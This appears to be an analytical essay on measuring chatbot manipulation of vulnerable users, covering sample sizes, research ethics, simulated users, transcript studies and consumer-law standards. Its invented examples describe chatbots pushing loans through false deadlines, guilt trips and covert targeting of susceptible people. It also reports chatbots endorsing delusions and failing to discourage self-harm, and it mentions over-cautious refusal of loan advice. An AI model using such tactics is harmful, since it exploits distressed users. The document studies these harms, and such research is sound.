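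Highly susceptible people share no trait that a recruiter could look for, so researchers would have to identify them by their reactions. They could, for instance, let 34,000 people talk with the model and select those who took the loan. About 17 of the 34 highly susceptible people would take it, but so would about 3,800 others, most of whom would have taken it anyway. Fewer than one in 200 of the selected people would be highly susceptible. Repeated trials on the same people would separate them better, provided that a person's suggestibility about loans stays stable between trials.

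### Harms nobody observes, and false alarms

A rare harm may not occur during a study. If n people use the model and none of them is harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. At a true rate of p, the chance of observing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If 10,101 people used a model and nobody was harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,400, which would be about 240,000 people among 800 million weekly users. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, a study would need about 300,000 participants and no cases of harm.

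This calculation also assumes that the participants are a random sample of users. If the study excluded everyone at risk, a finding of no harm would apply only to the people it admitted. If it included only ten highly susceptible people and none of them were harmed, the true rate of harm in their group could still be as high as 26%.

Testing many subgroups makes false alarms more likely. At the usual 5% significance level, each test has a one-in-twenty chance of finding an effect where there is none. With 20 independent subgroups and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Sabour and colleagues had this problem when they searched through 54 background factors.

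Researchers can keep the overall risk of a false alarm at or below 5% by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. But with 20 subgroups, the threshold for each is 0.25%, which would raise the sample needed for the vulnerable group from 680 to about 1,300 per arm. Researchers can keep the sample smaller by choosing in advance a few groups they have reason to expect harm in, and treating any other effect in the data as a hypothesis to test in the next study.

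The conventional settings, which allow a 20% risk of missing a real effect but only a 5% risk of a false alarm, may also be wrong for a safety test. Gan notes that researchers sometimes choose a more lenient significance threshold when missing an effect is the greater concern. An evaluator who thinks an undetected harm is worse than an unnecessary investigation could do the same, or keep the usual threshold and aim for 95% power, which would require about 1,130 vulnerable people per arm.

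### Why an experiment can't identify the most susceptible person

Even an unlimited sample would not reveal which individuals the model influenced, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without it. Suppose 30% of people change their minds with the model and 20% without it. The average effect is 10 percentage points, but the share of people whose minds the model changed could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. The table shows three possibilities that would produce the same experimental results.

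| What people would do | Fewest changed by the model | In between | Most changed by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change their minds either way | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Change only with the model | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Change only without the model | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Never change | 70% | 60% | 50% |

In the last column, the model persuades 30% of people but keeps another 20% from changing their minds when they would have done so without it, perhaps because it annoys them.

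Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proved that limits of this kind are the tightest the data allow. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) explains that assigning people at random does not help, because it does not show how one person's two possible outcomes are related. The same paper notes that the limits are reached only in extreme cases, so the true share probably lies between them. If researchers assume that the model never puts anyone off, the share is exactly 10%. That assumption may be reasonable for a model that gives friendly advice, but it is less reasonable for one that uses a pushy sales pitch.

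Recording more about the participants can narrow the range. Suppose one question identifies a fifth of the participants who nearly always change their minds, 90% of them without the model and 95% with it. Among the rest, 2.5% change their minds without the model and 13.75% with it. The overall figures are still 20% and 30%, but we now know the model changed the minds of at most 13% of people, because most of those who changed their minds with it belong to the group in which 90% would have done so anyway.

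Kallus also considers the average effect on the worst-affected fraction of people, which a rule about the most susceptible one in a thousand would seem to require. With a yes-or-no outcome, the model either changed a person's choice or it didn't. In the loan example, it pushed at least 1.235% of users into the loan, so everyone in the worst-affected thousandth would be someone it had pushed, and the effect on that group would be 100%. Every model with an average effect above 0.1 percentage points would fail a rule based on that thousandth. A useful rule would have to refer to people who can be identified beforehand, or to outcomes that vary by degree, such as the amount of money lost.

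Tracking beliefs during a conversation provides more detail but doesn't remove the basic difficulty. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a claim after every message from a persuasive chatbot. A statistical procedure then sorted 84 of them into 44 whose ratings barely changed and 40 whose ratings changed about eleven times as much on average. These groups don't necessarily correspond to resistant and suggestible people. Such procedures will produce two groups from almost any data, and each participant discussed only one claim, so someone who barely changed their rating might have changed it much more on a different subject.

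### What research ethics asks

Much of American research ethics goes back to *The Belmont Report*, which a national commission completed in 1979. The commission wanted researchers to consider first whether they need human subjects at all, and then to remove any risks the research doesn't require. If participants could suffer serious impairment, review committees should be "extraordinarily insistent" on a justification, usually a likely benefit to the participants themselves. Researchers must also show that involving vulnerable people is appropriate, given the risk, the condition of the group and the expected benefits.

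The Belmont Report holds that when research carries risks and offers no treatment, less burdened people should be asked first, unless the research is directly related to the condition of the group being studied. Many manipulation studies could use this exception, since testing people without debts can't show how a chatbot affects people in debt. The report also objects to choosing subjects because they are easy to manipulate rather than for reasons related to the problem under study. In a study of manipulation, being easy to manipulate can be part of that problem, which gives researchers a legitimate reason to recruit suggestible people. But the researchers could not easily be sure that those people had freely agreed to take part. Payment could also be a problem, because a sum that is ordinarily acceptable may put undue pressure on someone who badly needs it.

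Manipulation studies also usually have to hide something from participants, because a warning can change the result. The commission allowed this if the concealment is truly necessary, the hidden risks are no more than minimal, and the researchers have an adequate plan to tell participants afterwards where appropriate. The condition on hidden risks is the hardest to meet with vulnerable participants, because a chatbot that secretly plays on guilt for ten minutes may pose a minimal risk to a contented adult but a serious risk to someone who is suicidal.

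Akbulut and colleagues cite the commission for their refusal to cause participants real harm, but the commission was a little more permissive about risk. It wrote that "even avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful", and accepted that this can expose people to some risk. An experiment offering real predatory loans to desperate people would still be very hard to defend, but a conversation about imaginary loans with people in debt, followed by a careful explanation, might well be acceptable.

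Excluding vulnerable people from studies also has a drawback. The American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024), a set of slides on the main international code for medical research, attributes "enormous gaps in medical knowledge" to their default exclusion. The revised code requires researchers to weigh the harms of exclusion against the harms of inclusion. The same reasoning seems to apply to chatbots, even though most persuasion studies are not medical research. Sabour and colleagues screened out people with a mental illness, which protected those people from a few supervised conversations. But such people still talk to commercial products unsupervised, so their risk from those conversations is unchanged, and nobody has measured it.

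### Recruiting more people from groups at risk

Oversampling means recruiting more members of a group than its share of the population would provide. It need not be expensive. A study as large as Akbulut and colleagues' could detect the 5-point effect in the invented vulnerable group by reserving 1,360 places for its members, about 13% of the sample, if they all faced the same decision. A study of financial advice could sensibly oversample unemployed people. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, they seemed to make more harmful financial choices than people with full-time jobs, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

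Some groups are hard to recruit even for harmless research. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) paid people to complete shopping tasks with a customer-service chatbot. They sought about 40 people in each of several groups defined by country, age and dialect. They found only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over, and outside the United States they recruited only people aged 18 to 34. Even 40 people would be too few for most manipulation studies. A study that split them into two arms could reliably detect an effect on the loan decision only if it was about 37 points or larger.

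Low stakes and debriefing make oversampling easier to defend. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed their participants with a video and written explanations, followed by a compulsory comprehension quiz. An internal review board at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the study. Passing the quiz shows that participants understood what had happened, but not that their beliefs returned to what they were before the study.

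The main weakness of low-stakes studies is that people may behave differently when they have something to lose. Akbulut and colleagues ask whether results from benign experiments carry over to real harm. Research on phishing gives some reason for doubt, since older people looked more consistently vulnerable outside the laboratory. Low-stakes studies could also overstate vulnerability, because someone who casually puts a small bonus into an invented fund might be much more careful with their savings.

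### Simulated vulnerable users

A study can use a language model to play the vulnerable user, which puts no person at risk. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough example. It simulated users with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. Each wanted one of six things from the conversation, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky. The study covered 810 conversations with nine chatbots. The chatbots' replies were more concerning with these users than with simulated healthy adults, and most concerning with users who had psychosis or mania.

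This suggests that varying the user can expose behaviour that a test with one healthy simulated user would miss. But the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers told the simulating model to provoke failures while staying in character. The scores also depended on which models did the testing. On a scale from 1 (no concern) to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.02 when Anthropic's models played the user and the judge, and 1.9 when an OpenAI model did, though it ranked safest of the nine both times.

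Clinicians rated 44% of the conversations as reading like genuine ones, 36% as broadly plausible and 1% as clearly artificial. This shows only that the simulated patients sound right to professionals, and real patients might react differently to the same replies. *SimAI* (2026) ties its simulated patients more closely to real illness by building them from published case reports, but no real patients took part in its user study either.

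Direct comparisons of simulated users with real people have so far mostly involved healthy participants and everyday topics, and the results are not encouraging. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same customer-service tasks. On an index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of humans scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulated users were too cooperative and seldom pushed back when the chatbot made a mistake. Such users give a model little reason to manipulate, and they may also be persuaded too easily, so a test could overstate how persuasive the model is.

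Simulators also imitate some people less accurately than others. Seshadri and colleagues compared the chatbot's success rate with real customers to its success rate with simulated ones at each level of difficulty. The two rates differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points for American speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation was less accurate for a group whose older members were particularly hard to recruit. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the chatbot's success rate by up to 9 points.

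For persuasion, the closest comparison is *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), which recorded the opinions of 391 people in the UK before and after they read Reddit comments on subjects such as universal basic income and weight-loss drugs. Six language models then simulated each participant from that person's demographic details, personality and initial opinion. Five of the six showed no significant overall bias in one direction, so they might give a reasonable average. But the models changed their opinions more often than people did and by smaller amounts, and most produced too few extreme views. A simulated sample would therefore contain too few people who change their minds a great deal, and these are the people a test of high susceptibility needs to find.

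The personal details did not consistently make the simulations more accurate, so telling a model that the user is 80 years old, lonely and anxious may not help it simulate a vulnerable user. The person's initial opinion mattered much more, and without it all six models failed to predict people's final opinions. An evaluator can supply a real person's opinion about basic income, but it is harder to know what a person in the middle of a breakdown believes.

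Language models also respond to different kinds of persuasion than people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that models' judgements of which arguments would change someone's mind agreed only slightly with humans' judgements (0.08 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. Testing on simulated users could therefore make appeals to guilt and fear look less effective than they are.

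Moore, Goodman and colleagues built a user simulator around a network of related beliefs, each with a probability that the program updates after every message. A judging model rated its behaviour about as human-like as that of real participants (81 and 80 out of 100), compared with about 64 for ordinary simulators. This is promising, but a language model gave the scores, and the network covered debate topics rather than delusions or debts. The choice of simulator also changed which models ranked as most persuasive, so a company could get a different ranking by changing only the simulator.

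Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably better at imitating users, so simulation may improve more slowly than language models do generally. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (October 2026), the best specialised simulator produced a conversation that was both natural and faithful to its task 46.2% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the next best.

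### Review by clinicians

Clinicians can judge a chatbot's replies without exposing a patient to them, but they often disagree. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of how concerning a reply was. Different clinicians' ratings of the same reply had a correlation of only 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The clinicians who assessed ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI also disagreed.

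An evaluator can partly address this by averaging the answers of several clinicians. A single rating in the study had a reliability of 0.31. If the clinicians' errors are independent, the average of five ratings would have a reliability of about 0.69, and the average of ten about 0.82. Averaging does not remove errors that clinicians share, such as a mistaken belief about what calms a frightened patient.

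The automated judge correlated with individual clinicians at 0.49, slightly better than they did with each other. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that it was at least as reliable as an independent clinician. That is fair as a claim about consistency, but a judge that applies the same standard every time will often agree with a noisy human rater better than a second noisy rater does, even if its standard is wrong. The judge also agreed well with a psychiatrist who rated whole conversations (0.73), but he was the study's first author and had helped to choose what the judge should look for. Neither comparison measured what happened to patients, so the clinicians and the judge could both be wrong about which replies are harmful.

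### Real conversations

With records of real conversations, researchers don't have to guess how vulnerable people talk. Companies can search their own traffic, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, while outside researchers depend on volunteers. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts from 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm connected with chatbots. They gave newer models the transcripts up to a given message and recorded each model's reply. A judging model then checked the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or failing to discourage self-harm.

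When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and 41.1% of the time if it also received 350 earlier messages. A short test with real or simulated participants could therefore miss some of the danger to people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

Comparing GPT-5.4 with the original replies exaggerates the improvement, because the researchers deliberately selected harmful passages. In these passages, 86.2% of the original replies showed the delusion-related behaviours, compared with 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. But when GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals, answered the same messages again, only 50.3% of its replies showed them. The fairer comparison is therefore between 50.3% and 15.6%, which is still a considerable improvement.

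The judging model matched human decisions 77.9% of the time, which is good enough to reveal large differences but not small ones. The method also tests only one reply at a time. The user's next message always comes from the original transcript and responds to the old model's reply, so the method can't show whether a better answer would have calmed the person down. The eighteen people came forward because they had been harmed, so they are not a representative sample of vulnerable users. Privacy also limits what others can check. The researchers released conversations of about 20 messages after removing names and other identifying details, but found it infeasible to do this reliably for longer ones.

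Transcripts also have no control group, so they can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. A company that planned to introduce a new safeguard in stages could get closer to an answer by choosing at random who receives it first and comparing how the two groups fare. This would randomly assign a protection instead of a manipulation, so nobody would get a worse product than the existing one. Online platforms already run randomized experiments to check whether a change harms their users, as Kallus describes. A service with hundreds of millions of users would have enough people in even a very small group.

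The company would still need a way to recognise those people. In the earlier hypothetical example of a psychosis detector, only 63 of the 163 people flagged had psychosis. If the safeguard helped only those 63, the average benefit across everyone flagged would be about 39% of the benefit to those who were ill, and the study would need nearly seven times as many people to detect it. The company would also have to obtain consent, or persuade an independent review board to waive it, and find out what happened to people after they closed the chat.

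## What speaks for and against each choice of population?

Whose reactions should determine whether a chatbot passes is partly a moral question, so better measurements of its effect on each group can't settle it. The average reaction is the best guide to total harm, tests on vulnerable groups catch harm that a company could have foreseen, and a test of the chatbot's conduct catches attempts at manipulation that fail. Nearly every chatbot would fail a test based on the most susceptible individuals, so their reactions are better used to justify precautions than to set the pass mark. Consumer lawyers have already argued over much of this, but they mostly had in mind advertisements that looked the same to everyone, whereas a chatbot adapts to the person using it.

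### The average user

Measuring the average effect takes into account small effects on many people, which can do more damage than large effects on a few. Akbulut and colleagues note that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society, which is one reason they looked for effects well short of serious injury. In the invented loan example, ordinary users take more than three-quarters of the extra bad loans. An average also lets evaluators compare two models on a single number, if they recruit the same kind of people for both. A limit on the average doesn't take a useful product away from everybody because a few people react badly to it. Much the same argument led American regulators to move away from using the most gullible consumer as their standard.

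Some experimental evidence supports protecting everyone alike. In *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether regulators should protect all online consumers or only key groups. They offered a financial product on a fictitious trading website to about 1,800 people from Prolific. Some saw a neutral page, and others saw one of three "dark patterns", designs that push people towards a choice. Acceptance rose by 22.5 percentage points when the refusal option was less conspicuous, by 12.7 when refusing was tedious, and by 6.3 when people were shamed for refusing. Income and education made no significant difference to these effects, so Zac and colleagues favour broad restrictions that protect all consumers. However, the margin of error allows the combined effect, 13.9 points on average, to differ by about 4 points for each step in education.

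An average can hide severe harm to a few people. One way to address this is to average users' losses instead of their choices. With the losses assumed earlier (£1,000 for a vulnerable user and £100 for anyone else), the loan chatbot costs its users £3.44 each on average. If a bad loan cost a highly susceptible user £25,000, the average would rise to about £13.40, even though only one user in a thousand is highly susceptible. But this method requires putting a price on outcomes such as suicide. It also requires an estimate of the effect on the small group, so a tester who weights harm by severity has to study small groups anyway.

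### Vulnerable groups

If a company can foresee that its chatbot will harm people in debt, it seems wrong to let the company offset that harm with a mild effect on everyone else. Researchers can also recruit people in debt, which they can't do with the most susceptible people.

Kempermann and colleagues argue for scoring a chatbot's advice against users of differing vulnerability. They also tested whether it would be enough for vulnerable users to explain their situation so that the chatbot could adjust. Adding up to five facts about the user to each question did not fully close the gap between the safety scores given with and without knowledge of the user. This was true both for facts that regular chatbot users said they would be likely to mention and for facts that professionals said mattered most for safe advice.

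Critics object that labels such as "elderly" are crude. Zac and colleagues cite a survey by Stango and Zinman, who found that biases in decision-making varied more among the most educated people than between the most and the least educated. In the website experiment, the effect of age depended on the tactic. By the main estimates, a participant 20 years older than another was about 10 points more affected by shaming or by an inconspicuous refusal option, but about 8 points less affected by a tedious refusal, perhaps because older participants were more patient. The 8-point difference is only weakly significant, and other versions of the analysis suggest that the effect of age may level off among the oldest.

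Labelling a group as vulnerable can also stigmatise its members. A company that learns its older customers are easily influenced might stop discussing investments with anyone over 75, which would insult many of them and deprive them of a service. Groups defined by age, income or education also leave out people who are vulnerable for other reasons, such as a 40-year-old whose husband died last week.

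The reply is that testers need the label only for recruitment. If a chatbot pushes an extra 5% of people in debt into bad loans, that doesn't show that any particular debtor is gullible, and the company can fix the problem by changing the chatbot for everyone. Testers can also define groups by circumstances. Kempermann and colleagues' most vulnerable profiles combined several difficulties, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Defining groups this way works better for debt than for grief, since debt often lasts long enough for researchers to recruit people who have it.

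### The most susceptible individuals

The argument for choosing the most susceptible people is that even a tiny fraction of a large audience can be many people. Preston and Richards mention an advertising case in which only one person out of 13,000 reported the alleged false meaning, that Hi-C fruit drink was equivalent to orange juice. The FTC reasonably rejected the allegation. But the same rate among a billion chatbot users would be about 77,000 people, and some chatbots deal with more serious matters. Even specialised services can have large audiences. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, tens of millions of people report using AI companions. If a companion with 30 million users seriously harmed one in 100,000, it would harm 300 people.

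It is hard to find anyone who argues that the most susceptible person should set the standard. *Bringing Down the Average* (Cohen 2019) probably comes closest. It argues that judges in the United States and the EU should imagine a "less sophisticated" consumer than they do now, and above all one less sophisticated than themselves. Cohen argues that the existing standards disproportionately harm the poor, people in debt, minorities, women and the elderly, especially when they borrow. His consumer has ordinary biases and an ordinary grasp of finance, and judges would also consider whether the consumer was in a vulnerable situation. That would lower the sophistication judges assume to roughly the real average, which is still far above that of the most susceptible person in a thousand.

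The main objection is that almost any persuasive system would fail. Preston and Richards quote the advertising industry's own researchers, who thought it "completely unreasonable" to judge an advertisement by whether anybody at all misunderstood it. They had an interest in saying so, but they were right. A chatbot that persuades patients to take their medicine will eventually persuade somebody to take too much. Companies also have no reason to build a better model if every model fails the test.

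This objection defeats a pass mark based on the most susceptible people, but not a duty to take precautions for them. The European Commission took roughly this precautionary approach in its example of the well-being chatbot. A provider can meet such a duty without showing that nobody will be harmed. The duty can also be limited to severe harm, so a company needn't guard against every foolish purchase.

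### Conduct alone

Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always does what they call "process harm", because it fails to respect a person's ability to decide for themselves, even if it has no effect. A swindler, for example, has still tried to cheat a victim who sees through the lie. They also think testing a model's conduct is practical because a company can observe it reliably before release. Such tests don't require vulnerable people to take part.

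The evidence is against using conduct as a substitute for outcomes. In Akbulut and colleagues' public policy experiments, the more manipulative version of the model was not detectably more persuasive. Among individual cues, appeals to guilt or fear were associated with less change in belief, and maligning other people was associated with more. No cue was significantly associated with a change in behaviour. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting it.

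None of this matters to someone who thinks manipulation is wrong in itself and would object to a guilt trip even if it didn't work. But a count of cues doesn't measure how bad each one is. A guilt trip about a small donation counts the same as one that stops a suicidal person from calling a friend.

A tester also has to decide which conduct is manipulative, and there is no agreed definition. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account treats manipulation as trickery, an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are norms of belief, desire or emotion. This account is hard to apply to a language model because a tester would have to know what the model thinks those norms are.

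In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk proposes a different criterion, based on indifference. Roughly, influence is manipulative if whoever uses it cares whether it works but not whether it helps people see good reasons. This is easier to apply to a company that trains a chatbot to maximise sales or time spent in conversation, but it might also cover many ordinary products. Klenk warns that too broad a definition can overburden designers with requirements. He also says we need a reliable criterion to decide whether a health assistant is manipulating a user when it tells them to be ashamed of a meal. Some people would say it is, but others might have asked the assistant to be a strict coach.

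A model can behave differently with different users, so a tester who judges its conduct still has to choose a range of users to test it on.

### Where the comparison with advertising breaks down

Consumer law is a good guide to the basic trade-off, since courts and chatbot testers both have to decide how much to inconvenience the many to protect a few. However, its traditional standards assume that a judge can examine a particular message, which often isn't possible with online selling. In *Deception by Design*, Loyola law professor Lauren Willis describes companies that use algorithms to produce thousands of versions of an advertisement or website, each for particular people at particular times. A court can't examine them all, and it makes little sense to ask how a reasonable person would react to a message written for someone else. She argues that even randomised experiments fail, because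 researchers can't find participants who match the original audience or recreate the moment when the message reached them.

Her argument applies to chatbots with some changes. A chatbot will adapt to each participant just as it adapts to customers, so an experiment can test the whole system, and the number of versions is less of a problem. But testing it on participants who are calm, paid and forewarned doesn't show how it would treat someone who is desperate late at night.

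Personalisation also undermines the legal tests based on a significant minority. Willis told Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* (2026) that a seller can now deceive "all these little groups in slightly different ways". Suppose a chatbot divides its users into 50 equal groups and tells each group a different lie. Each lie misleads only 2% of users, which is below every percentage the FTC is known to have found sufficient, yet the chatbot has misled everybody. A tester will miss this if they examine each lie separately instead of counting all the false beliefs together.

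Sellers can also learn more about their customers than they once could. *Manipulation, Privacy, and Choice* (Martin, 2022) describes companies that pool data on people's online activity and search it for weaknesses such as financial distress. A company that runs a chatbot may not need to buy such data, because users often volunteer it. Users may also trust a chatbot more than an advertisement. Rory Van Loo, a law professor at Boston University, made this point to Bloomberg Law about AI shopping assistants, which people may see as helpers.

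The same ability to adapt lets a chatbot protect small groups with less effect on other people. If the FTC bans an advertisement because a few people misread it, everyone loses the advertisement. A chatbot can stop pressing a user who mentions unpaid rent without changing how it treats other users. The old argument against protecting the gullible is therefore weaker for chatbots than for advertising, though it still partly holds because a chatbot can misjudge who needs protection.

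Willis would handle the problem by looking at customers' beliefs instead of the seller's messages. If customers made a purchase under a false belief about something important, courts would presume that the business that profited had caused the belief, unless the business proved otherwise. An authority could apply this to the loan chatbot by asking borrowers what they thought the interest rate was. This approach wouldn't help someone who knew the rate but borrowed out of guilt. Willis limits her proposal to deception because there is no consensus on where fair persuasion turns into other kinds of manipulation.

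### Five chatbots and four rules

The table applies the four rules to honest and dishonest versions of the original loan chatbot and to three invented alternatives. The first three rules each allow an effect of at most 2 percentage points on their respective populations. The conduct rule bans false deadlines and guilt trips. The table lists effects for ordinary, vulnerable and highly susceptible users, in that order.

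| Chatbot | Effects (points) | Extra bad loans | Average user | Vulnerable group | Most susceptible | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives honest reasons | 1 / 5 / 40 | 12,350 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Uses false deadlines | 1 / 5 / 40 | 12,350 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Uses false deadlines that nobody believes | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Gives honest reasons, but only to ordinary users | 2.5 / 0 / 0 | 23,750 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
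| Uses guilt trips, but only on the highly susceptible | 0 / 0 / 40 | 400 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail, if tested on them |

The chatbot that causes the most bad loans fails only the rule based on the average. The one that does no damage fails the conduct rule, which is right if the purpose is to stop companies from trying to manipulate people, but strange if the purpose is to prevent bad loans. The last chatbot is arguably the nastiest of the five, but it raises the average by only 0.04 points.

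### A combined rule

A regulator doesn't have to choose one population for everything. It could require all of the following:

- Across all users, the chatbot increases harmful choices by no more than 2 percentage points.
- The same limit applies within each of a few named groups, such as people in debt and people over 75.
- The chatbot never uses certain techniques on anyone who shows signs of distress. The list might include false deadlines, appeals to guilt and attempts to discourage the person from seeking help.

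This rule would stop both versions of the original chatbot because of their effect on the vulnerable group. It would also stop the chatbot that pushes loans on ordinary users. The chatbot with the unconvincing deadlines would pass unless it used them on someone in distress.

The chatbot that targets the highly susceptible might still pass. In the example, these users share no known trait, but the chatbot must have found some cue that identifies them. If the cue is an expression of despair, the ban applies, and a tester could find the problem by sending the chatbot similar messages. But the tester would probably miss a cue like a favourite colour, which was used in one of the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

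A regulator might limit a ban on guilt trips to people in distress because people disagree about where ordinary persuasion ends, and a ban for everyone would have to settle cases like the strict health coach. When someone is in distress, the regulator can ban borderline cases too, because little of value is lost. Nobody benefits from false deadlines, so a regulator could ban them for all users.

### What the combined rule would cost

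Checking the limits for groups would require large samples, and how large depends on who has the burden of proof. An authority would need the 1,900 people per arm calculated earlier to prove a breach in the vulnerable group. Albert and colleagues would reverse the burden of proof in EU consumer law, so that companies had to show their designs don't exploit vulnerability. By the formula in the previous section, a company whose chatbot had no effect on the group would need about 3,500 people per arm to show that it was within the limit. If the effect were 1 point, which is also allowed, the company would need about 14,700 per arm. Recruiters would have to screen about 600,000 of the chatbot's million users to find that many vulnerable people.

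Each additional group also creates another chance for a compliant chatbot to fail. Suppose a company had to prove compliance for the average and for five groups, and each test had the usual 80% power. A company whose chatbot complied with every limit would then pass all six tests only about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ = 26%). Making the studies about 1.8 times as large would raise this to 80%, but a small company could hardly afford that. A regulator might instead accept studies just large enough to detect a serious breach, knowing that they would miss smaller breaches.

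The ban on certain conduct is cheaper to test, since evaluators can use scripted messages, but the chatbot has to recognise distress and will sometimes be wrong. Someone wrongly judged to be distressed loses nothing by being spared a guilt trip. But if a cautious company went further and refused to discuss loans with anyone who sounded upset, people who urgently needed to borrow would lose a source of advice. The ban also creates a privacy risk, because a record of who is distressed would be useful to anyone who wanted to exploit them. A regulator could reduce that risk by applying the ban only to signs of distress in the current conversation, but the chatbot would then miss a user who described a crisis yesterday and asks about a loan today.

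The limits also work only where people agree on what counts as a harmful choice. A regulator can define a bad loan by its interest rate and the borrower's income, but it has no comparable way to define a bad vote, and few people would want it to try. Only the restrictions on conduct would then apply to political persuasion.
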